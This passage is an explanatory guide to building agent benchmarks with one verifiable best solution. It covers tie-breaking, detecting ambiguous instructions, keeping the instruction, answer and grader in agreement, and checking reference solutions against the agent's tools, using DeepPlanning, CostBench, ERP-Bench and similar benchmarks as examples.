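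This calculation assumes that a small change in a price makes a small change in the total, but the coupon breaks that assumption. A and D add up to exactly 1,000. If A dropped to 519, A + D would lose the coupon and cost 999, so B + C would be the best cart at 950. A price change of 1 can therefore change the answer despite the margin of 50. A designer can find such cases by raising and lowering each price a little and rerunning the script. A total exactly on the threshold is still useful for catching a wrong inequality in the script, but then the designer must freeze the prices and show them to the agent unrounded.

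A very wide margin is also a problem because the agent can find the best cart with a rough estimate. If the task is meant to test exact calculation, the margin should be larger than the noise but small enough that estimating fails.

### How DeepPlanning arrives at one optimum

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team whose tasks are each meant to have one best solution. The task generator starts from a solution and adds restrictions in layers. The benchmark has 120 shopping tasks and 120 travel tasks, with each travel task in both Chinese and English. The agent can reach the data only through tools.

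1. It draws a base skeleton from the database. For shopping, this is a set of items with a common theme, such as clothes and shoes for a spring trip. For travel, it is a departure city, a destination and a date.
2. It adds personal constraints from a prepared pool, such as a product rating above 4.7 or a flight after 7:00 in the morning.
3. It adds environment constraints, which the request doesn't mention and the agent can discover only by using the tools. An attraction may be closed on the planned day, a flight may have few seats left, or a combination of coupons may make an expensive-looking cart the cheapest.
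4. It adjusts the candidate products, flights or other records until exactly one optimal solution remains.

A language model then turns the constraints into a conversational request. Human experts revise the request to make sure the language is natural, the logic is unambiguous and the solution is reachable.

In the shop example, the jacket and shoes are the skeleton, the minimum rating is a personal constraint, and the coupon is an environment constraint. The adjustment is raising jacket B from 550 to 600, and it has to come last because each added constraint can create or remove a tie. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how they confirm that only one optimum remains. One practical check would be to forbid the best cart and solve again, since a shopping task averages only 171 database records.

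Whether a solution is the only best one depends on the rules, and the coupon rules in DeepPlanning's shopping prompt can be read in two ways. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a cart totals 1,300 yuan, including 1,000 yuan of products from a single brand. The user has one coupon for 200 off 1,200 across the whole cart and two coupons for 60 off 400 within a brand. The example gives 200 as the best possible discount. But the prompt's general rule is to deduct the brand coupon first and then compare the reduced total with the other coupon's threshold. One brand coupon reduces the total to 1,240, which is still above 1,200, so the cart-wide coupon also applies and the discount is 260. The two readings can make different carts the cheapest, so a cart shown to be the only best one under one reading may not be under the other. An agent may be able to find out which reading is correct by trying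 the coupons, because the tool that adds a coupon to the cart checks whether it applies.

Uniqueness matters much more for the shopping tasks than for the travel tasks. For shopping, code compares the agent's cart with one stored cart and passes the attempt only if all the products match, so an equally cheap cart with different products would fail. For travel, the model Qwen-Plus-2507 converts the agent's written itinerary into structured data. Code then runs 21 checks for things such as opening hours, overlapping times and budget arithmetic, and checks every personal constraint. Any itinerary that passes all of these counts as correct, so two agents can visit the museums in different orders and both pass. Only individual choices, such as the highest-rated restaurant nearby, need a single right answer.

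The scores below are from January 2026 and are averages over four runs.

| Model | Products matched (shopping) | Whole carts correct (shopping) | Itineraries fully correct (travel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 84.8% | 54.2% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 80.6% | 51.7% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 80.0% | 45.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 80.4% | 44.2% | 18.9% |

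Gemini 3 Flash scores 60.0% on whole carts in the paper's text but 51.7% in its results table. Newer models may do much better on all of these tasks.

If an agent gets each product in a four-product cart right 85% of the time, independent errors alone would make about half its carts wrong. The gap between products matched and whole carts correct therefore does not by itself show that agents are bad at combining choices. The error analysis is better evidence. In 60 failed shopping attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking, the researchers recorded 52 failures of global optimization, such as missing the best combination of products and coupons. They recorded 101 such failures in 80 failed travel attempts, where one attempt could contain several.

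### Cheapest and shortest paths

Some benchmarks also measure how efficiently the agent reached its result, which requires a best path to compare with. In *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), every tool has a price, and the agent must complete a travel-planning task as cheaply as possible. A basic tool performs one step and has a random price between 15 and 25. A combined tool performs several consecutive steps, and its price is the sum of the basic tools' prices for those steps, plus or minus a small random amount. The agent sees all the prices at the start.

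No tool covers the whole task in one call, which leaves 15 ways to divide a five-step task among the tools and 127 ways to divide an eight-step task. The benchmark finds the cheapest way with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the lowest-cost route through a network. Random prices make ties unlikely. If two ways cost the same, the one with fewer calls counts as the best, and the prompt includes this rule.

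The strictest measure is the share of completed tasks in which the agent's calls exactly match those of the cheapest path. In results that Liu and colleagues first published in November 2025 and later revised, GPT-5 scored 95.5% on five-step tasks and 74.8% on eight-step tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 83.7% to 35.2%.

These figures are a poor measure of how much money the agents wasted, because the paths cost nearly the same. In the five-step tests, the random amount on a combined tool was typically between 0.1 and 0.2, while a whole path cost about 100. Always picking the tool with the lowest price per step found the cheapest path only 10.8% of the time but overpaid by just 0.27 on average. GPT-5 overpaid by an average of 0.31 on eight-step tasks, which cost about 160. In the paper's illustration, the best path costs 83.40 and the agent's costs 84.33. The agent overpays by about 1%, but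 its path counts as 100% different because it uses none of the same tools. Readers need both the exact-match rate and the overpayment, and CostBench reports both.

CostBench also shows that a larger margin makes the task easier. When Liu and colleagues increased the random amounts, the path costs spread further apart and the models found the cheapest path more often. Two benchmarks with the same kind of task can therefore produce very different scores if their margins differ, which is a good reason to publish the margins.

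A benchmark can measure efficiency without making it a condition for passing. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) generates two correct plans, one naive and one optimal, for each office task, such as canceling a meeting or replying to an email. The naive plan wastes calls, for example by looking up a date that the user already gave, or by completing five to-do items one by one when a single call could complete them all. On the test tasks, naive plans average 4.52 calls and optimal plans 2.11. As a cross-check, a separate program removes or merges unnecessary calls in each naive plan, and the result always has the same number of calls as the optimal plan.

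An agent in the benchmark passes if the final state is right, its answer contains the required facts, nothing unrelated has changed and it has followed the safety rules. The grader records extra calls separately. The safety rules exclude paths that are harmful or succeed by luck, without requiring one particular path. An agent must ask before it deletes something or sends an email, and it must not repeat an action such as creating an event. In some tasks, the user gives a first name that fits more than one contact, and the agent fails if it guesses which person is meant instead of asking, even if the guess is right.

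Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a similar position on written plans in *Agent Planning Benchmark*. A model judge grades each plan against the task's requirements, and it doesn't mark a plan wrong for differing from the reference if the plan is feasible and respects the constraints.

*DetourBench* (2026) computes the length of the shortest path but doesn't require the agent to take a particular path. Each task is a network of records and actions, and opening a record or taking an action adds 1 to the path length. The agent can return directly to any record it has discovered, so backtracking adds nothing. A program explores every reachable state in order of distance from the start and stores the minimum number of actions needed, along with one path of that length. If an agent needs 20 actions and the minimum is 15, its efficiency is 15/20, or 0.75. Any other path of 15 actions would score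 1, so ties between shortest paths don't affect the score.

Running the same search from the point where an agent stopped shows how far the agent still had to go. In runs from August and November 2026, five models tried 25 tasks three times each.

| Model | Tasks completed | Efficiency on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 0.890 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 0.803 |
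| Qwen3.6 Plus | 60.0% | 0.806 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.7% | 0.836 |

All five models completed eight of the tasks on every try, but they differed in efficiency. On one task with a minimum of 15 actions, Claude Opus 5 averaged 17.0 and GLM-5.2 averaged 21.7. Neither repeated an action or made an invalid one. GLM-5.2 spent its extra actions reading records it didn't need. The developers chose most of the tasks partly because the models performed differently on them, so differences of this size may be less common in other tasks.

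### Is a full-information path a fair standard?

A program that computes the shortest path has full information about the environment, but an agent has to look things up first. In the shop, the shortest path to the right cart takes three calls: add A, add D and apply the coupon. An agent that first searches for jackets, searches for shoes and reads the coupon terms needs six. Measured against the shortest path, that agent is half as efficient as one that guessed A and D without checking any prices.

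*DetourBench* removes most of this problem by making the final action available only after the agent has opened the records on which the decision depends. If the shop's checkout stayed locked until the agent had seen both product lists and the coupon terms, the minimum would be six calls, and guessing would not reduce that number. However, a locked checkout proves only that the agent opened the records, not that their contents affect the right decision. *DetourBench* tested this for four of its 25 tasks by changing key facts and checking that the correct decision changed too.

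The program still has an advantage when several records look alike. Suppose the coupon terms are on one of five pages with similar titles. The program opens the right page first, while an agent that can't tell which page is right opens three on average, making two extra calls even if it plans well.

In one experiment, DetourBench tested how much agents depend on a clue about where to look. Each of 40 problems asked which version of a rule was in force on a given date, and was run with and without a sentence pointing the agent to a tool that shows the rules as of that date. The tool, the right answer and the minimum number of actions stayed the same. Across four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, removing the sentence reduced the success rate by 41 percentage points. Even when the same model solved the same problem both times, average efficiency fell from 0.763 to 0.637 without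 the sentence.

The standard is more questionable when it also limits how many actions an agent can take. DetourBench allows an agent one and a half times the minimum number of actions, and 95 of the 99 failures in the main test came from reaching that limit. Half of those attempts ended within three actions of success. Repeated and invalid actions made up only 7.6% of the steps in the failed attempts. Some of these agents may have been searching sensibly among similar records when they ran out of actions. No other limits were tested, so it is unknown how many would have finished with a few more actions.

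A fairer standard would be the best strategy for someone who starts with the same information as the agent. This is much harder to compute because it must account for every environment that fits what the agent has seen so far. An easier substitute is a simple search program that opens similar records in the order listed. The designer can report the agent's action count next to that program's count and the full-information minimum. The problem hardly arises in CostBench's basic setting, because the agent has the complete price list before its first call.

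### Accepting every solution that reaches the best value

τ-bench (2024) already needed instructions that led to a single outcome, because it grades the final state of its database. Rana and Ivanov quote the 2025 paper on its successor, τ²-bench, which describes the instructions as carefully crafted to help ensure "a single, solvable path." A request to book any flight on Friday would not meet this requirement, but a request for the cheapest direct flight on Friday morning might.

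Rana and Ivanov object that such tasks sacrifice realism to make checking easier. Many real requests have several good outcomes, and people rarely give enough detail to single one out. DeepPlanning's examples of personal constraints include a request to keep total spending above 4,500 yuan, which would be unusual for someone looking for bargains. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their generated requests may differ from those of real users.

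The objection is weaker when the goal is to minimize the sum of many varied prices. Exact ties are rare there, and a designer may only have to change a few numbers that no user would notice. The objection is stronger when the options are interchangeable. In a case Rana and Ivanov describe for ERP-Bench, their benchmark of business-software tasks, two customers each order 10 units of the same product. The warehouse has 5 units, and two suppliers offer the rest with the same price and delivery time.

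The company has to buy 15 units, and the lowest possible cost is the same whichever of the two suppliers it uses. If the agent can split both the purchase and the stock, there are 16 ways to divide the 15 units between the suppliers and 6 ways to divide the 5 stocked units between the customers. That makes 96 equally good plans, before counting different order dates. A preference for fewer suppliers would reduce the number but still leave a choice between the two suppliers. Only an arbitrary rule that few managers would ask for could settle that choice, such as taking the supplier whose name comes first in the alphabet.

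ERP-Bench therefore uses a solver to compute the lowest cost, and its grader accepts any final state that meets all the requirements at that cost. The generator uses a tie-break to choose which solution to store, but only so that rerunning it produces identical files.

This freedom makes the grader more complicated. It has to check every requirement and calculate the cost from the records in order to accept a plan that the designer never saw. ERP-Bench runs an average of 56 checks on an easy task and 123 on a hard one. If the designer forgets a check, an agent can break that requirement and still pass. Comparing the agent's cart with one stored cart is much simpler and has no such gap, but it fails every agent that finds a different cart of equal value.

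Having a single best solution is better when the designer controls the data, the result is small and the options differ, as in the shop. It also makes partial credit easy, because the grader can count how many products match. Accepting every solution with the best value is better when the options are interchangeable or the data are real and should not change. The designer then needs a program that can check any final state.

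When a task has only a few tied solutions, the designer can store them all. The designer finds them by solving the task repeatedly, excluding each solution already found, until the cost rises. With jacket B at 550, the first two runs find the carts A + D and B + C, both at 900. The third finds B + D at 930, so the search stops. The grader then accepts either of the 900 carts, and the instruction can stay as the user would have written it.

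## Keeping the instruction, the answer and the grader in agreement

A test for ties checks only one reading of the instruction. In the shop, "the cheapest jacket and shoes" could mean the lowest list prices or the lowest total at the checkout. The answer is A + C by list price, at 970, but A + D after the coupon, at 900. Each cart is the only best one under its own reading, so forbidding the best cart and solving again would not reveal the ambiguity. The designer has to look for other readings separately.

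Jin and Zhu give designers a testable definition of ambiguity. A question is ambiguous if it has several reasonable readings that produce different results on the database in use, or if it leaves the required output unclear. By this definition, 78 of the 498 questions they checked in BIRD Mini-Dev (16%) and 18 of the 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (15%) were ambiguous.

### Choices that an answer depends on

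Whoever writes an answer script has to settle every detail before the script can run, including details the instruction never mentions. The table gives seven examples from the shop. Each example changes only what its row describes.

| Choice | What the request leaves open | Best cart under each reading |
|---|---|---|
| Price | "Cheapest" could refer to list prices or to the total after the coupon | A + C by list price, A + D after the coupon |
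| Units | The user wants shoes in size 9, and D comes in a UK 9 but not a US 9 | A + D for UK sizes, B + C for US sizes |
| Rounding | The user wants ratings of at least 4.0, and D's stored rating of 3.96 appears on the page as 4.0 | A + D by the displayed rating, B + C by the stored one |
| Boundary | The user wants ratings "between 4 and 5", and D has exactly 4.0 | A + D if 4.0 counts, B + C if it doesn't |
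| Date | The coupon is valid "until July 31", and the agent places the order at noon that day | A + D if the last day counts, A + C if it doesn't |
| Tie-break | Jacket B costs 550, so two carts come to 900 | A + D or B + C |
| Output format | The user asks which products to buy, and each has a name and a product number | A + D either way, but the grader may recognize only one form |

If shoes D are unavailable, the best choice of jacket changes too. Jacket A with shoes C costs 970 because the total doesn't reach the coupon threshold, while jacket B with shoes C does reach it and costs 950.

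Real benchmarks get the same details wrong, even where the question is clear. Jin and Zhu found two BIRD questions that ask for values strictly between two limits, but the stored queries use an SQL operator that includes them. Four queries in Spider 2.0-Snow convert the last date of a period to midnight at the start of that day, so they omit nearly everything that happened that day. Nine BIRD queries compute a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which makes a person born in December a year too old for most of the year. In seven Spider 2.0-Snow tasks, the grader rejects every answer that still contains quotation marks, a requirement missing from the questions.

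Scientific tasks also involve choices of method, which the instruction can leave unclear. Experts reviewed 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, and revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues and classified 21 as missing or unclear information in the instruction. One question asked for "benign" genetic variants but didn't specify whether to include those classified as "likely benign". Another asked for the average density of certain sites in a genome but didn't specify how to calculate the average. Suppose one chromosome has 100 sites in 100 million DNA letters and another has 30 sites in 10 million. Dividing all the sites by the total length gives about 1.2 per million, but averaging the two densities gives 2 per million.

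### Recomputing the answer under each reading

Once a script computes the answer, testing other readings is cheap.

1. Go through the reference solution and mark every point where it makes a choice, such as a column, filter, inequality, date, formula or output format.
2. For each choice, list the alternatives that a competent person might pick after reading the instruction and looking through the environment.
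3. Rerun the script with each alternative. Change one choice at a time, then try combinations.
4. Compare the results in the same way as the grader, with the same tolerance.
5. If the answer changes, state the intended choice in the instruction. If there is no natural way to state it, drop the task.

If every reading of the instruction gives the same answer, the wording can stay. Even ten choices with two options each produce only 1,024 combinations, which a script can usually work through quickly. The designer should repeat the procedure after editing the data, since a reading that made no difference before may now change the answer.

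The second step is the hardest to do well, particularly for the person who wrote the reference solution. Tu and colleagues suggest that authors become fixed on their own solution and take its hidden assumptions for granted. In one BIXBench task, the instruction asks for all genes whose activity differs significantly between groups, but the reference program first discards two of the samples. The expert reviewers did not flag this, but all five language models that Tu and colleagues used as auditors did. It therefore helps if another person, or a language model that has seen only the instruction and the environment, lists the alternatives.

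*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell et al., 2026) makes data-science tasks ambiguous on purpose and uses a checklist to confirm that the edits worked. The task must have at least two reasonable readings. Both the request and the data must leave those readings plausible. The choice between them must change something a competent solver would do, and the edit must not have removed any unrelated information. The first three items also work as a test for accidental ambiguity. The test includes the data because a request that is vague on its own, such as "Predict the count", is clear if the data has only one column of counts.

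Their results also show that ambiguity can make a score depend largely on luck. In 51 of the tasks, they named the column that the agent should predict either val_1 or val_2, gave the other name to a decoy column, and asked for a prediction of "value". In tests published in May 2026, five agents, using models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the wrong column on 39% to 63% of these tasks, and none of them pointed out the ambiguity. Someone choosing at random would be wrong half the time. The problem would be hard to spot from the agents' output, because they produced working models and well-formed files.

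For example, Jin and Zhu corrected a BIRD question that asked which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest time on the third lap. The original didn't specify whether to return the driver's name or ID, or whether to consider one year's race or all of them. The corrected question asks for the driver's ID and covers every year.

The stored query also sorted lap times as text, character by character, which puts a time of 11 minutes below one of 2 minutes. This bug didn't affect the original result. Jin and Zhu corrected the query and added an invented driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes, so a query that sorts the times as text now returns the wrong driver. They changed the database for six of the 100 BIRD questions they reviewed, so that right and wrong queries would return different results. Reasonable readings of an instruction should lead to the same answer, or the instruction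 should rule out all but one of them. Wrong methods should lead to a different answer from the correct one, because otherwise the grader can't detect them.

### Two mismatches in ScienceAgentBench

An instruction can be clear and still contradict the other parts of the task. ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks in scientific data analysis, which its creators and nine subject experts reviewed over several rounds. Tu and colleagues still found 12 defects with their auditing tool, BenchGuard, that the creators later confirmed.

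The instruction in one task is to analyze a file of heart recordings called `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. An agent that follows the instruction can't be expected to produce the stored result. Tu and colleagues rate this defect as critical, a level they reserve for tasks that are impossible or fundamentally broken. They suggest naming the supplied file in the instruction.

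In the other task, the agent has to produce an ordered list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters. The antiviral drug foscarnet can be written as `OC(=O)P(=O)(O)O`. The grader searches the list for the word "Foscarnet", so it fails an agent that uses the requested notation and can pass one that writes drug names instead. The designer can change the grader to compare SMILES strings or change the instruction to ask for names. Comparing SMILES strings takes some care because the same molecule can have several valid ones.

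The remaining defects include a wrong path for saving the output, a requirement that no agent could meet, and confusion between a correlation coefficient and R², a related measure of fit. For a straight-line fit, a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an R² of 0.64, so anyone who checks can easily tell the two apart.

The ScienceAgentBench team has since released a corrected version. In 2026 results, the corrections raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3-8B from 6.5% to 8.2% and that of Qwen3-32B from 14.7% to 15.0%. Both models fail most of the tasks in either version, so stronger agents may gain more from the corrections.

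### Generating all four parts from one specification

In both tasks, a detail appears in two places, and the two versions differ. Rana and Ivanov regard such artifact drift as a fault in how designers build benchmarks. If people write the four parts separately, they can check for agreement only afterward, and every later edit can make the parts diverge. Their remedy, Anchor, generates all four from one source.

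1. An expert describes a type of work, such as buying stock to fill customer orders. The description covers the records involved, the decisions to make, the rules, the objective and the actions that the software allows.
2. An engineer turns the description into a constraint program, in which variables represent the decisions, constraints represent the rules and a formula represents the objective. Details such as prices, deadlines and order sizes remain adjustable.
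3. A generator draws values for those details. The open-source solver CP-SAT then looks for a solution and a proof that it is optimal. If it fails, the generator discards the sample.
4. Four translation programs turn the solved problem into the instruction, the environment, the reference solution and the grader.

In the shop, the specification would contain the products, the minimum rating, the coupon threshold of 1,000 and the discount of 100. The translation programs would put the threshold in the coupon's terms and in the checkout, and the solver would use it to find the best cart, A + D. If the designer raised the threshold to 1,050 and regenerated the task, A + D would lose the discount and B + C would become the best cart at 950. The coupon's terms, the checkout, the stored answer and the grader would all change together. A designer who edited the coupon's terms by hand could easily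 forget to update the other three.

Rana and Ivanov used Anchor to build ERP-Bench, which has 300 tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage sales, purchasing, stock and production. One of the easy tasks is small enough to solve by hand. Four customers have ordered 32 office panels in total, due in six to eight days, and the warehouse has 27. The panels sell for 442.85 each, and newly bought panels must have a profit margin of at least 28.7%.

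Two of the four supplier offers would take 12 and 18 days, which is too long. A three-day air delivery costs 380.63 per panel and on its own would leave a margin of only 14%. The last offer takes six days and costs 278.72, for a margin of 37%, but the minimum order is 11 panels. The reference solution therefore buys 11 panels, although only five are missing.

The margin rule shows how the parts stay in agreement.

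| Part of the task | How the margin rule appears in it |
|---|---|
| Instruction | A sentence that requires a margin of at least 28.7% on new purchases |
| Environment | A setting in the Odoo database with the value 28.7 |
| Reference solution | A purchase order that gives a margin of 37.1% |
| Grader | A check that runs with the value 0.287 |

Ten freelancers with at least five years' experience of such software spent roughly 40 hours in total producing 29 workflow patterns. Some patterns involve only purchasing. Others require the agent to choose between buying and manufacturing, or to recover after a supplier cancels or a production line breaks down. The generator turned the patterns into 300 tasks in about 11 minutes. The 40 hours do not include the engineers' work on the constraint program and the translation programs, which Rana and Ivanov describe as the main cost of the method.

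### How agents did on ERP-Bench

Rana and Ivanov tested coding agents, which wrote scripts that called Odoo directly; browser agents, which used its web pages through a text description of each page; and computer-use agents, which worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. Agents didn't have to match the stored plan. Ten combinations of model and method tried all 300 tasks five times each. Rana and Ivanov stopped two others, the computer-use runs of GLM-5V and Kimi K2.5, after more than 500 attempts each without passing a task. The scores are from May 2026.

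| Method | Model | Met all constraints | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 36.5% |
| Coding | GLM-5.1 | 45.7% | 30.6% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| Coding | Kimi K2.5 | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Browser | Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.1% | 27.3% |
| Browser | GPT-5.5 | 12.7% | 9.5% |
| Browser | GLM-5.1 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Browser | Kimi K2.5 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.0% | 22.3% |
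| Computer use | GPT-5.5 | 9.5% | 7.7% |

Over the ten complete combinations of model and method, agents met every constraint in 25.9% of attempts and earned a full score in 17.4%. A full score requires reaching the optimum and linking each purchase to the customer orders it serves, so the share that reached the optimum could be slightly higher. These averages depend on the mix of models and methods, so they don't describe any one agent well. GPT-5.5 met all the constraints almost five times as often with scripts as with a browser, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 did nearly as well with either. Developers have released stronger models since May, so the figures are a poor guide to how hard the tasks are now.

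Most failures came from violating constraints. Attempts that met every constraint averaged 93.4 out of 100 for optimality, and about two thirds of them earned a full score. Among the coding agents' failures, 69% involved timing. In one, GLM-5.1 calculated the right number of units to build but scheduled the work before the parts could arrive. GPT-5.5, working from screenshots, identified that the warehouse already had enough stock for the only acceptable order but still created a purchase order.

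### The samples that the generator rejected

The generator discarded 732 samples while producing 300 tasks. Simple checks removed 275 of them before the solver ran, and the other 457 failed at the solver. In the main text of their paper, Rana and Ivanov describe all 732 as infeasible, meaning that no solution could satisfy the rules, but also say that the 457 were solver timeouts. A timeout does not prove that a problem is infeasible. *Parameters*, a chapter of an online guide to CP-SAT, explains that the solver returns "unknown", not "infeasible", when it has found no solution but has not proved that none exists.

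If the 457 samples did time out, some may have been good tasks that the solver couldn't finish within the limit, which was 15 seconds on the last try. The benchmark would then favor problems easy for the solver. These may be easier for agents too, since Rana and Ivanov found that agents did worse on tasks with more solver variables and constraints.

An appendix to the same paper contradicts this, reporting 408 results of "infeasible" and 59 of "unknown", which add up to 467 instead of 457. If the appendix is right, the solver proved most of the rejected samples impossible, and the bias toward easy problems would be small. Designers who use this method should record the solver's result for each rejected sample and retry the unknown ones with more time. Some bias will remain, because the method can't produce a task unless the solver can prove which solution is best.

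### What a common source cannot fix

The translation programs can make mistakes. Ivanov and Rana (2026) write on their project website that the parts of a task built with Anchor "can't disagree", but their paper, *ERP-Bench*, is rightly more cautious. Suppose the shop's specification applies the coupon to orders of at least 1,000, but the template for the coupon's terms reads "orders over 1,000". A careful agent would conclude that A + D doesn't qualify and choose B + C, and the grader would reject that choice. The real software can also have default settings that the constraint program leaves out, so an agent could follow every rule in the instruction and still get a result that the designer didn't foresee.

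An error in the specification leaves all four parts consistent with each other but wrong. A mistyped coupon threshold matters little in an invented shop, as long as every part uses the same number. A tax benchmark, however, has to match the actual tax rules. If the specification omits one, the instruction, stored answer and grader can all support the same wrong refund, and an agent that applies the law correctly will fail.

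Replaying the reference solution won't expose such an error, because the solution and the grader both contain it. Someone has to compare the specification with the law, or with how the business operates. Rana and Ivanov had practitioners review early tasks for this reason. Corrections are easy to apply. According to the dataset card for *ERP-Bench*, developers who change the solver's logic or a template should regenerate the affected tasks and retest them with the reference solution and an agent that does nothing.

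The method also excludes a lot of office work. Rana and Ivanov list tacit managerial judgment, negotiation, persuasion in writing, and anything whose result lies outside the company's records. For example, a purchasing manager might pay a little more to keep a reliable supplier. A constraint program can include that preference only if someone states how much reliability is worth, and then the agent no longer has to make the judgment.

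### How explicit a fair task should be

Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that their instructions are more explicit than many real requests. A manager would rarely write out a margin of 28.7% along with every customer's budget. The agent needs access to every constraint, or the grader would penalize it for breaking rules it couldn't have known. But the constraints don't all have to be in the instruction. ERP-Bench leaves some for the agent to find in the database, including in notes attached to suppliers and products.

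The instruction should state what the user means and leave out what the agent can discover. An agent can find out whether the coupon still works on July 31 by applying it, but it can't learn from the shop whether the user wears a UK or a US size 9, so the instruction has to include that. The wording can make the meaning clear without revealing the solution. "The lowest total at checkout" rules out A + C and leaves the agent to find the discount, whereas "the cheapest after the coupon" reveals that there is a coupon.

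Tu and colleagues make the same distinction in their audits. They prompt the auditing model to ignore gaps that an agent can fill from the files, such as column names, and to report choices of method that the files don't specify, such as a significance threshold. They also describe a case of too much detail, in which an expert reviewer added a request for a decimal instead of a percentage to a BIXBench question, although the grader already accepted both.

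The question is harder when finding the method is part of the test. In *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, Wu describes a task in which agents had to model photosynthesis in a leaf. Wu's coding agent reran the reference calculation with other defensible constants and formulas, and some results failed the grader badly. Wu refused to put the constants in the instruction, arguing that current agents can easily program a model once they have all the numbers. Wu wanted to test whether agents could find the right model and its constants in the scientific literature.

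The solution was to name the family of models that the reference followed and leave out the equations and constants. Wu's rule is to say as little as possible but to "give the context needed to make the target unique." An expert who knows the subject can then pass, and an agent that picks the wrong paper or combines the equations incorrectly fails for a good reason. Wu gives no results for the revised task, and a name may not be enough if the published versions of a model differ. The designer can test this by rerunning the calculation with each published version and checking that the grader accepts every result.

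*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured what happens when a grader checks rules that the instruction leaves vague or omits. It used 48 tasks with complete instructions and six variants of each, in which the goal, the background information or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The grader applied the original requirements to every variant. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, made 20,160 attempts in total across four harnesses.

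When constraints were vague or missing, the share of tasks that agents finished fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of attempts that obeyed the constraints fell by 73.0 points. If a designer accidentally leaves a rule out of the instruction, the score can therefore fall sharply even though the agents are just as capable. Unclear goals reduced the share of finished tasks by 57.2 points, partly because some agents stopped to ask a question and received no reply. Unclear background information increased token use by about 66,600 per attempt on average. The ranking of the agents also changed between conditions, so removing information does more than lower every score by the same amount.

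Real users do leave things out of their requests, and a benchmark can test how agents respond. The right response is often to ask. When Stoisser and colleagues let agents put one question to a model that knew the intended reading, the agents recovered much of the performance they had lost to ambiguity. But the agents were poor judges of when to ask. They asked too many questions on clear tasks when the prompt encouraged asking, and guessed on ambiguous tasks when it discouraged asking. A benchmark of this skill needs clear and ambiguous versions of the same tasks, a simulated user who can answer, and a grader that credits questions only when the request is ambiguous.

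## Checking the reference solution against the agent's tools

The instruction, the answer and the grader can be consistent with each other and still require a result that no agent can produce. The answer script reads the shop's database directly, while the agent sees only what its tools return. Suppose the search tool leaves out shoes D, perhaps because somebody filed them under the wrong category. The script still finds A + D at 900, but the best cart the agent can find is B + C at 950, so the agent fails even if it does everything right.

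Such a failure leaves a record much like that of an agent's mistake, so the fault can stay in a benchmark for a long time. Princeton HAL, a Princeton University project that evaluates agents, reports on its *Benchmark* page that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench have known faults in their grading or specification. Some have contradictory answer keys, and others ask for actions that are impossible because the dates have already passed. Princeton HAL left the faulty tasks out of its cleaned version.

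### Five checks on the reference solution

A designer can catch many of these faults by writing the reference solution as a sequence of calls to the agent's tools. The checks below are ordered from the least work to the most.

1. Every step names a tool that the agent has.
2. Every argument matches the tool's signature, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types.
3. Every value in a call comes from the request or from the result of an earlier call.
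4. The whole sequence runs in the agent's harness, with the agent's permissions, and ends in the correct final state.
5. The number of calls fits the agent's limit and leaves room for exploration.

A program can do the first two checks without running the reference solution. In the shop, these checks would catch a reference step that calls an internal pricing function, or one that passes a product's name to a tool that accepts only product numbers.

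The third check exposes the missing shoes. The add-to-cart tool accepts any valid product number, and the designer knows D's number from the database, so a replay of the reference calls would run without error and end with the right cart at 900. The designer finds the fault only by asking how the agent would have learned the number.

| Reference call | Value it needs | Where the agent gets the value |
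|---|---|---|
| Search for jackets | The word "jacket" | The request |
| Search for shoes | The word "shoes" | The request |
| Read the coupon terms | None | |
| Add A to the cart | A's product number | The jacket search |
| Add D to the cart | D's product number | The shoe search, if it returns D |
| Apply the coupon | The coupon code | The coupon terms |

### Tracing values to their sources

*SAP* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses source labels that would suit this check, though they were built for generating training data. Each argument's label gives its origin, such as the starting state of the environment, the result of an earlier call or an earlier message from the user. Before the program accepts a value from an earlier step, it looks for that value in the record of what has already happened. It then runs the call immediately, so a wrong value causes an error at the step that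 used it.

The label for the starting state needs the most care. The agent can't read that state directly, so in Tian and colleagues' design it gets those values from the user's message or a read-only call. A designer who accepted "it's in the database" as a source would approve the reference solution with the shoes that the agent has no way to find.

A plain text search for each value would raise false alarms, because a correct value doesn't always appear word for word in the record. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, distinguish five cases. The value may be visible in the text the checker receives, or only in a part of the record that was cut. It may match after a change of format, as when "July 31" becomes 07-31. It may be a default in the tool's description, or it may match nothing because the agent has to infer it. A checking program should convert formats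 and accept documented defaults. For any value that still has no match, the designer should write down the calculation that produces it.

Using a language model for this check brings back the false alarms. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues tested seven model judges on FC-RewardBench, letting each judge see the tool's defaults. They set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. The judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the dialogue.

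The check should cover only the text that the agent receives, since many harnesses cut long results. In one example, a car-rental search returned 8,560 characters, and the correct vehicle number began at character 2,946. The judges saw only the first 1,000 characters, and all four in the example rejected the correct number. An agent with the same cutoff would not see the number either.

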